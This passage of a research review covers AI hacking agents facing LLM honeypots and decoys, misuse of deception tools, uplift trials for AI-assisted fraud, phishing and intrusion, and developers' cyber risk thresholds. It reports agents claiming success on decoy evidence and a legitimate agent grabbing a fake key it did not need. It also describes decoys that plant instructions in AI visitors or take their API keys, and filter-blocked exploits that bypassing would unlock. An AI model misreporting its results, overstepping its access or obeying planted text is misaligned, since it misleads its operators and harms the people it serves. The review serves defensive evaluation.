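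The agents cost about 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots on average, which suggests that a defender could afford to keep an attacker busy. Slow responses were a practical problem. The fastest honeypot models took more than three seconds to answer a typical request, and Claude Haiku 4.5 took almost 14. A different type of model cut the response time to 0.6 seconds. Some further changes meant to improve the honeypots led agents to recognise them more often.

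The honeypot's design mattered a great deal. The researchers also adapted Trapster, an existing honeypot framework that can use a language model, and the agent they tested it against recognised the adapted version 99% of the time. Trapster was not built to imitate such detailed applications, which put it at a disadvantage, but the result shows that adding a language model is not enough to make a honeypot convincing.

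A longer session gives the defender more to learn from, but Honeyval can't show that the defender's real systems are safer. A test that could show this would need to include a real target alongside the decoys and record which one the agent breaks into.

### Decoys beside a real target

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, ran a large test of this kind on 15 web applications with known flaws. They attacked each application with four agents, each built on a different model, for a total of 60 agent-application pairs. Each agent had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 actions per attempt. A pair counted as a break-in if any attempt succeeded.

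| Defence | Pairs (of 60) in which the agent broke into the real application |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Thirteen fixed traps, planted in advance | 29 |
| Cowrie, a honeypot with prepared replies | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, a honeypot that uses a language model | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The fixed traps failed because the agents ignored them or dropped them after a quick check, then went back to the real application. AgentSnare instead builds its decoy during the attack. When an agent looks at a part of the fake machine that does not exist yet, a small language model writes that part to suit what the agent has done so far. An ordinary program then checks the new material against a record of everything the agent has already seen, and uses that record to answer later queries. To train the small model, the researchers had a simulated attacker react to several decoys at each step and kept the one that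 best held its attention.

Consistent replies seem to be an important part of this. In a separate test, a different attacker could break into 6 of the 15 applications. A general-purpose model that improvised each reply still left 4 exposed. Adding the consistent record left 1 exposed, and the full AgentSnare system left none. These numbers are small, but they fit the survey's finding that honeypot designers kept adding components to track the state of the fake machine.

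The real applications stayed reachable and vulnerable throughout, and about half of the agents' actions went somewhere other than the decoy. The applications were protected partly because agents treated the task as finished. Nearly 90% of their claims of success rested on evidence from the decoy. A criminal who discovered that the stolen data was worthless could send the agent back with a larger budget, so zero break-ins in three limited attempts does not show that the applications would stay safe. Another limitation is that Wang and colleagues were comparing their own system with other people's.

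A second test of a similar idea, *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026), found much less protection. It placed one decoy page beside one genuinely vulnerable page and attacked the site with eight publicly available agents, each run on two models. Without a defence, the agents succeeded in 46 of 48 runs. With a decoy that adapted its replies to the agent's behaviour, they succeeded in 38. Two agents accounted for most of the drop, going from 11 successes in 12 runs to 5. The other six succeeded in 35 of 36 runs without the decoy and 33 of 36 with it.

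The two tests probably had different results largely because the real flaw was easier to find in one than in the other. AgentTrap's agents nearly always found it when left alone, whereas AgentSnare's succeeded in only about half of the pairs even with three attempts. An agent that has found a way in has little reason to look elsewhere. The systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

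### Decoys or repairs?

If an agent exploits the real weakness directly, the obvious alternative to decoys is to fix that weakness. Most tests of deception compare decoys with no defence at all, so they don't show whether an ordinary repair would have worked as well. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026), a study by an independent researcher, compares decoys with a repair.

Ghifiardi set up a mock service holding invented records, with a web page that leaked the key to them. In a first trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the site. In both runs with decoys, the agent read the leaked key and copied the records in six requests, without touching the decoys. Ghifiardi then redesigned the defence to put the bait where the leak had been, and ran a small open-weight model 20 times under each of three conditions.

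| What the agent found at the weak point | Runs (of 20) in which it stole the records | Runs (of 20) in which the defence cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing, because Ghifiardi had fixed the leak | 0 | 0 |
| A fake key that triggered an alarm | 0 | 19 |

Fixing the leak prevented every theft by itself, so the fake key could not prevent any more. The fake key added an alarm and a way to identify and block the client that had used it. With the repair alone, the defender would not have known that an intruder was there.

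This is the clearest evidence so far on what decoys contribute, but it comes from one artificial service and a model with only 4 billion parameters. The service had only one way in, and the agent knew in advance where to look. A real company can repair only the flaws it knows about, and an agent that finds one flaw repaired will try others. AgentSnare left the flaws open, which is closer to the situation of a defender who hasn't discovered them yet. Together, the two studies suggest repairing known flaws first and using decoys to catch attackers looking for unknown ones.

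The alarm is most useful when something acts on it quickly. In a separate demonstration on Google's cloud service, Ghifiardi linked a honeypot to the gateway that controlled access to the records. The attacking client held a valid key, but after it logged in to the honeypot, the gateway refused its next request for records, about 0.3 seconds after the login began. Another client still completed all 100 of its requests.

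### Moving the attack to a copy

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026), a language model reads the application's source code before any attack, predicts where an attacker would probe, and plans decoys accordingly. A fixed program then monitors each client. Once it classifies a client as an attacker, it silently sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets.

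The researchers tested the defence on 40 web applications with Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker, and then with ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. They also built 20 new tasks that they had not used to design the defence.

| Attacker and tasks | Break-ins to the real application, no defence | With planned decoys and the copy |
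|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX's attacks still worked. In the runs with this defence, it broke into the copy on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The program usually identified ARTEX after five or six requests, before its attack was ready, so the successful exploit hit the copy. A defender can watch the working attack there and learn about the flaw. But if the program decided more slowly, or the attacker kept changing identity, the same exploit could reach the real application.

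Roh and colleagues did not test a version that simply blocked the clients it identified. In more than half of its runs, ARTEX was detected because it attacked a part of the application that the model had marked as risky, which required no decoy. A good filter might have protected the applications equally well by refusing the request. The extra benefit of the copy would then be what the defender learned and what the attacker wrongly believed.

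Planted secrets sometimes deceived the attacker ARTEX, which reported one as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks across two versions of the defence. In five of those reports it also described another item as a decoy, so recognising one decoy did not stop it from accepting another. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the two attackers differed in too many ways to attribute this to the model alone.

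### When the attacker expects decoys

Most of these agents had no special training or instructions for recognising decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an agent recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when told what to look for, compared with 19% without that help.

The AgentSnare paper tested its system against the same deception-aware agent, Rouxii. Rouxii broke into three of the 15 applications without a defence and none with AgentSnare. This could again be chance, because if the defence had no effect, all three differences would favour it one time in eight. Rouxii was more careful about what it reported than an agent that used the same model without the added suspicion. Of Rouxii's success claims, 78% were based on decoy evidence, compared with 97% of the other agent's. Rouxii still spent about 40% of its actions on the decoy. Suspicion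 therefore helped, but on this evidence it did not let the agent avoid a decoy that fitted the application around it.

Suspicion can also hurt attackers. Gemini CLI's false alarms suggest that an agent too quick to suspect honeypots will abandon real targets. Honeyval tested this more directly by comparing agents that were told about honeypots with agents that were not. The informed agents showed no consistent loss of hacking ability, so defenders can't count on the mere possibility of decoys to make AI attackers worse.

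### How deception tools can be misused

Deception can also mislead innocent people and AI agents. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) places misleading content in copies of six well-known websites, including Amazon and Gmail, and measures whether it diverts agents that are doing ordinary jobs for their users. A criminal who diverts a shopping assistant and a defender who uses a decoy to divert a hacking agent both exploit the agent's tendency to rely on what it reads.

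The risk is greater when a decoy takes something from its visitor. Besides distracting the attacking agent, AgentTrap tried to obtain its API key, which gives the agent access to its language model. It obtained the key in 9 of 48 runs. Several agents refused because their models correctly identified the request as an attempt to steal credentials. Another was safe because its design kept the key away from the tools that handled the website. A hostile website could use the same method on an honest company's agent, even though a defender may have a good reason for taking an attacker's key. The key might also belong to someone the attacker stole it from.

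Some researchers have built honeypots that try to run code on the attacker's own machine. Pasquini and colleagues say that such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hack-back, meaning a counter-attack on the intruder's systems. Their alternative stays on the defender's side, offering fake services that require an agent to do something revealing, such as writing a short explanation, before it receives the bait. From what the agent does, the system identified which of 15 models was behind an attack about 90% of the time. In a separate test, it identified which of four scaffolds was in use 92% of the time. This could help investigators link attacks. An attacker could also use it to find out which model a company's legitimate agents run on and choose an attack to suit.

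Counter-attacks can unintentionally hit bystanders. When Vero and colleagues told their honeypots to slip instructions to visitors that seemed to be AI agents, the honeypots also did so while answering harmless test requests. They passed 62% of ordinary tests, down from 84%. The tactic also worked poorly against attackers, who recognised the honeypots twice as often and left sooner.

AI agents also weaken the assumption that only an intruder would touch a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key searched anyway, found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Roh and colleagues' system carries a similar risk, because a user it mistook for an attacker would unknowingly continue in a fake application. In their test for such errors, the system never mistook a simple link-following program for an attacker, but real customers do many more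 things that could look suspicious.

The tools for testing deception are more directly dual-use. Perry shortened the code for one scripted attacker from 1,596 lines to 94, a larger reduction than it gave the defence. An attacker could use it to rehearse against likely defences until they found a way around them. They would first have to know the target's network well enough to copy it, and Singer and colleagues say that fully describing a complicated network is laborious even for its owner. Honeyval measures how often agents recognise a honeypot. The Honeyval researchers note that a defender can use this measure to make honeypots more convincing, and an attacker can use it to improve an agent.

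Attackers can also flood a honeypot with requests to run up a large bill for its owner or use up the owner's allowance, since every reply from a commercial model costs money. AgentSnare estimates that keeping 32 attacking agents busy at once would cost between $35 and $485 an hour, depending on the commercial model. Its own small model runs on a single graphics card and avoids those fees.

Much of the potential for misuse depends on the decoy's design. A decoy that collects credentials or sends instructions to its visitors would need few changes to become an attack tool, while one that only records visits and raises an alarm is hard to turn against anyone. Ghifiardi recommends treating contact with bait as strong but inconclusive evidence of an attack, and responding in ways that are narrow and easy to undo. In his system, a client that used the bait, a fake key, lost access for 15 minutes,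 and other clients were unaffected.

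## How much does AI help a person who wants to deceive or attack others?

### Measuring uplift

In most of the tests described so far, an AI system attacked or defended by itself. Uplift is how much AI adds to a person's own performance. Developers and governments increasingly use uplift to judge which models need stronger safeguards.

To measure uplift, researchers usually run a randomised controlled trial. They divide comparable people into two groups by chance, give one group access to AI, and set both groups the same task. If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and *p*₀ is the share who succeed without it, then

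uplift = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Researchers have to assign access to the AI at random because people who choose to use it may also be more skilled or more motivated. In that case, simply comparing users with non-users would overstate how much the AI helps.

The answer depends heavily on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Imagine that 10% of novices complete a task with no help, 25% with a search engine, 35% with last year's model and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is then 30, 15 or 5 percentage points. A company deciding whether to release the model may care most about the smallest number, which measures what the release would add to the tools criminals already have, while a government planning its defences needs the larger ones. Evaluators who compare each model only with the one before it may miss a large change that builds up in small steps.

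Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies and found many practical problems. Researchers can't recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals instead. Participants in the control group can secretly use a chatbot more easily than a drug trial's control group can get the drug. The model may also change during the study. One expert noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests. Another pointed out that novices who have never used AI may gain little from it at first and much more after six months of practice. When a new model comes out, researchers can't simply rerun the study as they would a benchmark, because they need new participants.

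### CyberSecEval 3

Meta made an early attempt to measure these risks in July 2024, when it released its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested both automated deception and help for human attackers.

In the deception test, a model chatted with a simulated victim, played by another language model, and tried to persuade it to do something unsafe. A judge model scored 250 conversations for each model. Four people also graded a small sample from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90 and the largest Llama 3 model 2.62. The judge's scores correlated strongly with theirs (0.89). According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the judge counted 14% of the largest model's attempts as successful, and 24% of a smaller Llama 3 model's. These numbers allow a rough comparison between models, but a simulated victim may be much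 easier or harder to fool than a person.

For the second test, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems, spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model and then an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3. Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, while experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

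Everyone used the model in the second hour, so practice in the first may have made it look more helpful than it was. Some participants were also short of time by then, which would have made it look less helpful. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices over a search engine was marginal and inconsistent. That conclusion was reasonable given the noisy results, but it was based on a chatbot from 2024.

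### A test of help with fraud

Evaluators can ask a model for help themselves and grade its answers, instead of recruiting participants. This is much cheaper and lets them test many models under the same conditions. AISI took this approach in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which covers romance scams, the impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. Law enforcement and policy experts helped check that the scenarios were realistic.

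Evaluators can learn little about a crime that takes many steps from a single question, so each test was a conversation of 12 messages, two for each of six stages from planning to expansion. The researchers wrote versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. The user stated a criminal purpose in half of the conversations and concealed it in the rest. Testing 14 models in various settings produced 1,674 conversations and 20,088 graded responses, and the team ran each test five times.

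Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded every response on two scales. Actionability measures whether the response contains something a criminal could use directly. Information access measures whether it goes beyond what a person could readily find on the web.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no response | Refusal or no response |
| 2 | Generic information | Roughly what a basic search would find |
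| 3 | A tailored draft that still needs work | Better organised than the results of manual research |
| 4 | Material ready for use | Detailed guidance, including how to solve problems |
| 5 | A tool that works under human oversight | New insights or details that are hard to find |
| 6 | A tool that needs very little human direction | Predictions of future developments |

On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, and on information access, 67.5% did. Mai and colleagues concluded that information from the models provided relatively minimal uplift unless users made extensive efforts to get around the safeguards.

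The second figure is less reassuring than the first because it means the grader judged that nearly a third of responses organised information better than a search would. The averages also depend on the mix of conversations. A careful criminal would conceal the purpose of a request, and doing so raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access.

Safeguards explain much of the result. Only 5.6% of all responses scored 4 or more on actionability, but the share was 22.5% for two open-weight models that third parties had modified to remove their safety training. One of these, a small version of Llama 3.1, had the highest average actionability of any model when the user concealed the purpose. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. The test therefore measured the models' compliance at least as much as their capability.

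Mai and colleagues call their test conditions "low-effort elicitation". They used fixed messages, so the simulated criminal never adapted to a reply or pursued a promising answer. They tried some simple, ready-made ways of overcoming safeguards, which made no detectable difference. They say a more skilled effort would probably get more help. The test also left out voices, images and video, although much of the reported fraud involving AI uses fake images and video. The newest models tested date from 2025.

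Another weakness is that the study relied on expert judgement to compare chatbots with web search. Nobody in the study searched for the same information or attempted a fraud, even a simulated one. The results are good evidence of what ordinary chatbots would tell an unskilled criminal who makes little effort, but much weaker evidence of what a determined criminal could accomplish.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

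Phishing messages trick people into giving away information or opening something harmful. Spear phishing tailors these messages to the recipient. A model can help with this without telling the attacker anything new, because the attacker needs a finished message rather than an explanation.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested this with 101 participants in four groups.

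| Who wrote the messages | Participants who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control group (ordinary phishing emails) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI-written emails had a measured success rate of 54%, the same as the human experts' emails and 42 percentage points higher than the ordinary emails. AI would therefore raise a novice's success rate to that of the experts, while an expert would mainly save time. With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, so the study can't show that AI and the experts were exactly equal.

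A much larger experiment supports the general finding. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent messages to about 7,700 people, personalising some with information from the web. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, gives the increase in clicks from personalisation as a factor of 2.4 in one place and three in another. Either would be a large effect. Human attackers have always been able to add personal details, but at a much higher cost.

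In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults in the United States AI-written messages with four levels of personal information. Across 1,436 ratings, the odds that people would say they would open the link (the chance of saying they would divided by the chance of saying they wouldn't) rose by 28% per level, so they roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). However, details that were wrong or didn't fit the person's work made people suspicious. The participants knew that every message was fake and only said what they would do, so the results don't show how many people would click in an ordinary inbox.

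Some frauds depend on a relationship that lasts for weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to chat with two strangers every day for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it for the AI and 18% for the human. They also reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human.

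These percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Since everyone received both requests, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people agreed to both. The two-sided *p*-value would be about 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 0.18 if none of them did. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps. The human partners had only six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than experienced fraudsters. The study still shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week with people who didn't expect one.

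A test that counts only successes per message would miss what may be AI's largest effect on fraud. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separates the ways in which AI could increase harm. In simplified form,

expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In Heiding and colleagues' trial, AI matched the experts' success rate. But if AI makes each message cheaper, attackers can send more of them, and people who previously could not afford to attack may start. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, 2024), estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences. This estimate relies on assumed costs and returns and is much less certain than the click rates.

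### Trials with novices and experts

Breaking into a computer usually takes more steps than writing a message, and chatbots have helped people less with break-ins. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people a series of security challenges and let about half of them use AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

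On the easiest of three complete attack chains, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

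The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Even if all 157 people had been in one comparison and about half had succeeded, AI would have had to raise the success rate by about 22 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Dividing the participants by skill made smaller effects even harder to detect. Safeguards may also have reduced how much AI helped, since half of the people with AI had at least one request refused.

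The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the chatbots gave them some basic skills, or simply enough confidence to continue. That would matter for misuse because many would-be attackers may give up early.

A smaller study found clearer uplift on simpler tasks. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) analysed 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight tasks. Those who could use AI-written code progressed 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a second analysis, a person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outperforming a person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. That result was not statistically significant (46% to 72%). The evidence favours a modest benefit of very uncertain size.

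The weaker performers in this study gained the most, and RAND's novices also appeared to. AI may not account for all of this pattern, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in NeuroGrid, a hacking competition, 120 teams with AI agents completed more of the challenges than 958 teams without them. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. Teams chose whether to use AI, so these differences may partly reflect which teams chose it. They may also mean that getting good results from an agent took some skill at the time.

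### When the agent does the work

A model whose answers contain little new information plausibly gives little uplift when a person has to carry out the attack, because that person still needs the skill to act on the answers. This conclusion is much less plausible when the model can carry out the attack itself.

RAND's follow-up study is the best test of this so far. Newer agents solved each of the trial's challenges in under an hour, while the human participants had been allowed up to eight hours and the help of chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running on models available in April 2026. Model fees for the whole set of challenges came to less than $20. The agent's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

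A novice who hands the whole task to such an agent doesn't need to understand how the attack works. If *s* is the share of novices who can get an agent running and get it to attempt the task, and *a* is the agent's success rate, then the novices' success rate with AI is roughly *s* × *a*. On the harder challenges, their success rate without AI, *p*₀, was close to zero and *a* was close to 1, so the uplift would be roughly *s* and would depend little on how much novices could learn from the agent.

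RAND did not measure *s*, because its researchers ran the agent themselves. Sperisen and colleagues argue that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete these challenges, though they accept that some people would find the installation daunting. Safeguards could lower *s* further. In one case, an agent also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. The challenges were also puzzles without active defenders, so the same reasoning would overstate the uplift against a well-protected company.

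Even so, the follow-up shows how quickly an uplift result can become outdated. Aguirre and colleagues' trial ended in January 2026, and three months later a publicly available agent could do what its participants could not. Their finding of little uplift still applies to people using 2025 chatbots, but it is a poor guide to what a novice could do with an agent now.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that 13 coding models refused to explain harmful software more often than they refused to write it, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. These figures come from the researchers' own unpublished tests. Their review also found that none of 13 public collections of harmful coding requests reported a standard measure of how well its graders agreed. If the pattern holds, a model could look safe when tested only for information and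 still provide a working harmful program.

For fraud, the inference is weak for similar reasons. Mai and colleagues' scales allow for tools that act by themselves, but the models they tested could only reply with text. In Gressel and colleagues' trial, the agent held the conversation itself. It still did not do everything a criminal would need, since people inside real scam operations told the researchers that senior staff take over to extract the money. An agent could therefore replace much of the labour in such a fraud and still leave a novice unable to complete one alone.

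## How much capability is too much, and who decides?

Attack tests and uplift trials show what a model can do, but someone must decide which results would justify delaying or restricting it. Developers try to settle this in advance by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. A sensible threshold has to connect the tests to the harm the developer wants to prevent.

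### From a feared outcome to a test

Evaluators use threat modelling to work out who might use a model to cause harm, how they would do it and where the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and drawing on past disasters and expert opinion. Evaluators then write a detailed scenario that covers the attackers, the weaknesses they exploit, the steps they take and the likely damage.

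In 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's health service with ransomware, which makes data unusable until the victim pays. Evaluators worried about a similar attack would look for the steps that stop most criminals from carrying one out. A model that helps criminals get into hospital networks changes little if they can already buy access cheaply. But if they struggle to write software that gets past a hospital's defences, evaluators should test whether the model can write it.

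Scenarios based on past attacks can miss methods that only become practical with AI. They also depend on assumptions about attackers' skills and resources. The Forum therefore advises developers to state these assumptions openly and to revise their scenarios as attackers change their methods.

### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues turned this approach into a four-stage procedure at Google DeepMind. They first put together a set of typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Their sources included the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which came from more than 20 countries, and Google's records of real break-ins. They chose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

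- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands to a database through a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit
- zero-day attacks

In the second stage, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the parts of an attack that cost the attacker most. They studied records of break-ins and asked ten of Google's security experts about 13 major attacks, including those on Equifax and the Irish health service. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google expert would need to repeat each attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year, and called any part that made up at least 10% of the total cost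 a bottleneck.

| Stage | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These figures come from the judgement of ten people at one company, and leaving out a single attack could change them a great deal. Without SolarWinds, a large espionage campaign discovered in 2020, the average cost of the last stage of an attack fell from $525,000 to $16,500.

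For the third stage, the researchers chose 50 capture-the-flag tasks that tested the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The tasks came from the unpublished collection of the company Pattern Labs, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The fourth stage was to run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much the model would reduce the cost of attacks.

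### What a pass rate leaves out

The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with a limit of 30 commands per task. It solved both of the simplest tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That conclusion is now out of date because models have improved greatly since early 2025, but the results still illustrate the weaknesses of a pass rate as a measure of capability.

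The overall score of 11 out of 50, or 22%, depends on the mix of tasks. If each of the four difficulty levels had counted equally, the same answers would have produced a score of 43%. A pass rate also treats every task as equally useful to an attacker. A cost measure instead gives more weight to the stages that cost more. One simple version is

share of total cost saved = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₇*s*₇,

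where *w* is a stage's share of the original cost and *s* is the fraction of that stage's cost that AI saves. With the averages in the table, halving the cost of weaponization would save 18% of the total, while halving the cost of installation would save less than 2%. Even if weaponization became free, the attacker would still have to pay 64% of the original cost. The collapse in costs that Rodriguez and colleagues fear would therefore require AI to help at several stages.

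An AI system with a low pass rate can still save an attacker a lot of money. Suppose an attempt costs $5 and works one time in ten. The average cost per success is then $50, far less than the cost of a day of an expert's time. This assumes that failed attempts have no other consequences for the attacker. On a closely monitored network, nine failed attempts might alert the defender, who could then block the tenth.

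The cost of an attack is harder to measure than whether it succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues propose comparing how long a task takes, how reliably the model completes it, how much expertise the user needs, and how easily the model can repeat it against other targets. Expertise is especially hard to price because a novice might have been unable to complete the task however much they spent. The paper's published results are mostly pass rates, with a chart of the stages where AI might reduce costs, so they don't show how well scoring all four factors would work in practice.

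Sorting the results by skill was still useful. Gemini succeeded in 40% of tests of operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but in only 6% of tests of exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that evaluators had focused too much on exploits and neglected how AI could help an attacker stay hidden.

### Four kinds of threshold

A developer can define "too much" in terms of computing, ability, outcome or risk.

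A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. It is the easiest kind of threshold to measure, and a developer can apply it before running any tests. But a larger training run does not always produce a more dangerous model.

A capability threshold describes something the model can do, such as finding and exploiting a zero-day by itself. This is close to what people worry about, though tests can measure the wrong abilities or fail to bring out the relevant ones. An outcome threshold describes a harmful event the model could make possible, such as the automated takeover of a company's network. It is more clearly connected to harm, but evaluators have to build a realistic version of the event to test for it.

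A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm. A developer might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. This is the most direct approach, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably.

Most developers' frameworks use capability thresholds for cyber risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining a compute threshold, to identify models that need attention, with a comparison to an existing model, to see whether the new one is materially more capable. This would save effort on weak models, but it could miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking.

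### What companies count as too much

The Forum found that its members' frameworks typically contain versions of the same two thresholds, one for models that greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for models that can carry out an entire attack without human help. The two overlap more as agents improve, because novices can hand them the whole task. Autonomy adds a separate danger, since one operator could attack many targets at once, day and night.

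Companies describe these dangers in quite different words. The wordings below date from January 2026 and come from the Forum and from a longer comparison in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

| Company | What the model would have to do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | How much help is "material" |
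| Anthropic | "Significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks | How much improvement is significant |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How to estimate the harm, and when it is severe |
| Magic, a developer of coding models | Make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure | What these things cost now |
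| Meta | Automatically take over a company-sized network protected by best practice | What counts as best practice |
| Microsoft, "Critical" level | Give a low-skilled person "meaningful uplift" in exploiting major flaws, or let well-resourced experts carry out effective new strategies against hardened targets | How much help is meaningful, and what "hardened" means |
| OpenAI, "High" level | Remove obstacles to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | How hardened is reasonable |

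Some entries are only one of several conditions that the company sets. Meta, for instance, also has a threshold for large-scale automated fraud.

"Significant" and similar words are vague partly because uplift depends on what the AI is compared with. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new AI only with earlier AI can gradually make a dangerous level of ability seem normal. The Forum also asks whether uplift should be counted cumulatively. A small amount of help to each of 100,000 people could do more damage than a large amount to one.

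"Hardened" broadly means made difficult to attack, for example by adding layers of protection. Meta's two examples of best practice are installing every available update and requiring more than a password to log in. Many ordinary companies do both and still have weaknesses that an expert could find. A browser maker might have a much higher standard in mind.

Numbers can make a threshold clearer. One of Meta's scenarios involves flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find, on average. An early version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at important cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. But a numerical threshold helps only if someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. To apply Magic's threshold of a tenfold reduction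 in cost, evaluators would need a good estimate of what each kind of attack costs today, and Rodriguez and colleagues' survey shows how rough such estimates are.

Some developers had no cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues found that Nvidia and Cohere acknowledged the risk but set no threshold for it, and that xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks.

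### A threshold in use at Amazon

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company applied one of these thresholds. Amazon tested its model on questions about security and on 40 public capture-the-flag tasks. Its security teams also tried to use the model to write malware that avoids detection and to find unknown flaws. Nova Premier scored higher than the previous model on the security questions but solved no more of the practical tasks. Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release.

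The conclusion may have been correct, but the tests were a poor measure of capability. In one task, the model worked out how to attack the program, but a content filter stopped it from writing the final attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training, rather than a lack of knowledge, explains some of the other failures. The tests therefore partly measured compliance, although Amazon's threshold concerns capability. Someone who bypassed the filters might have got more help than the scores indicate.

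Amazon also named outside reviewers for its tests of biological, chemical and nuclear risks and of automated AI research, but its own staff carried out the human-led cyber tests.

### Turning judgement into probabilities

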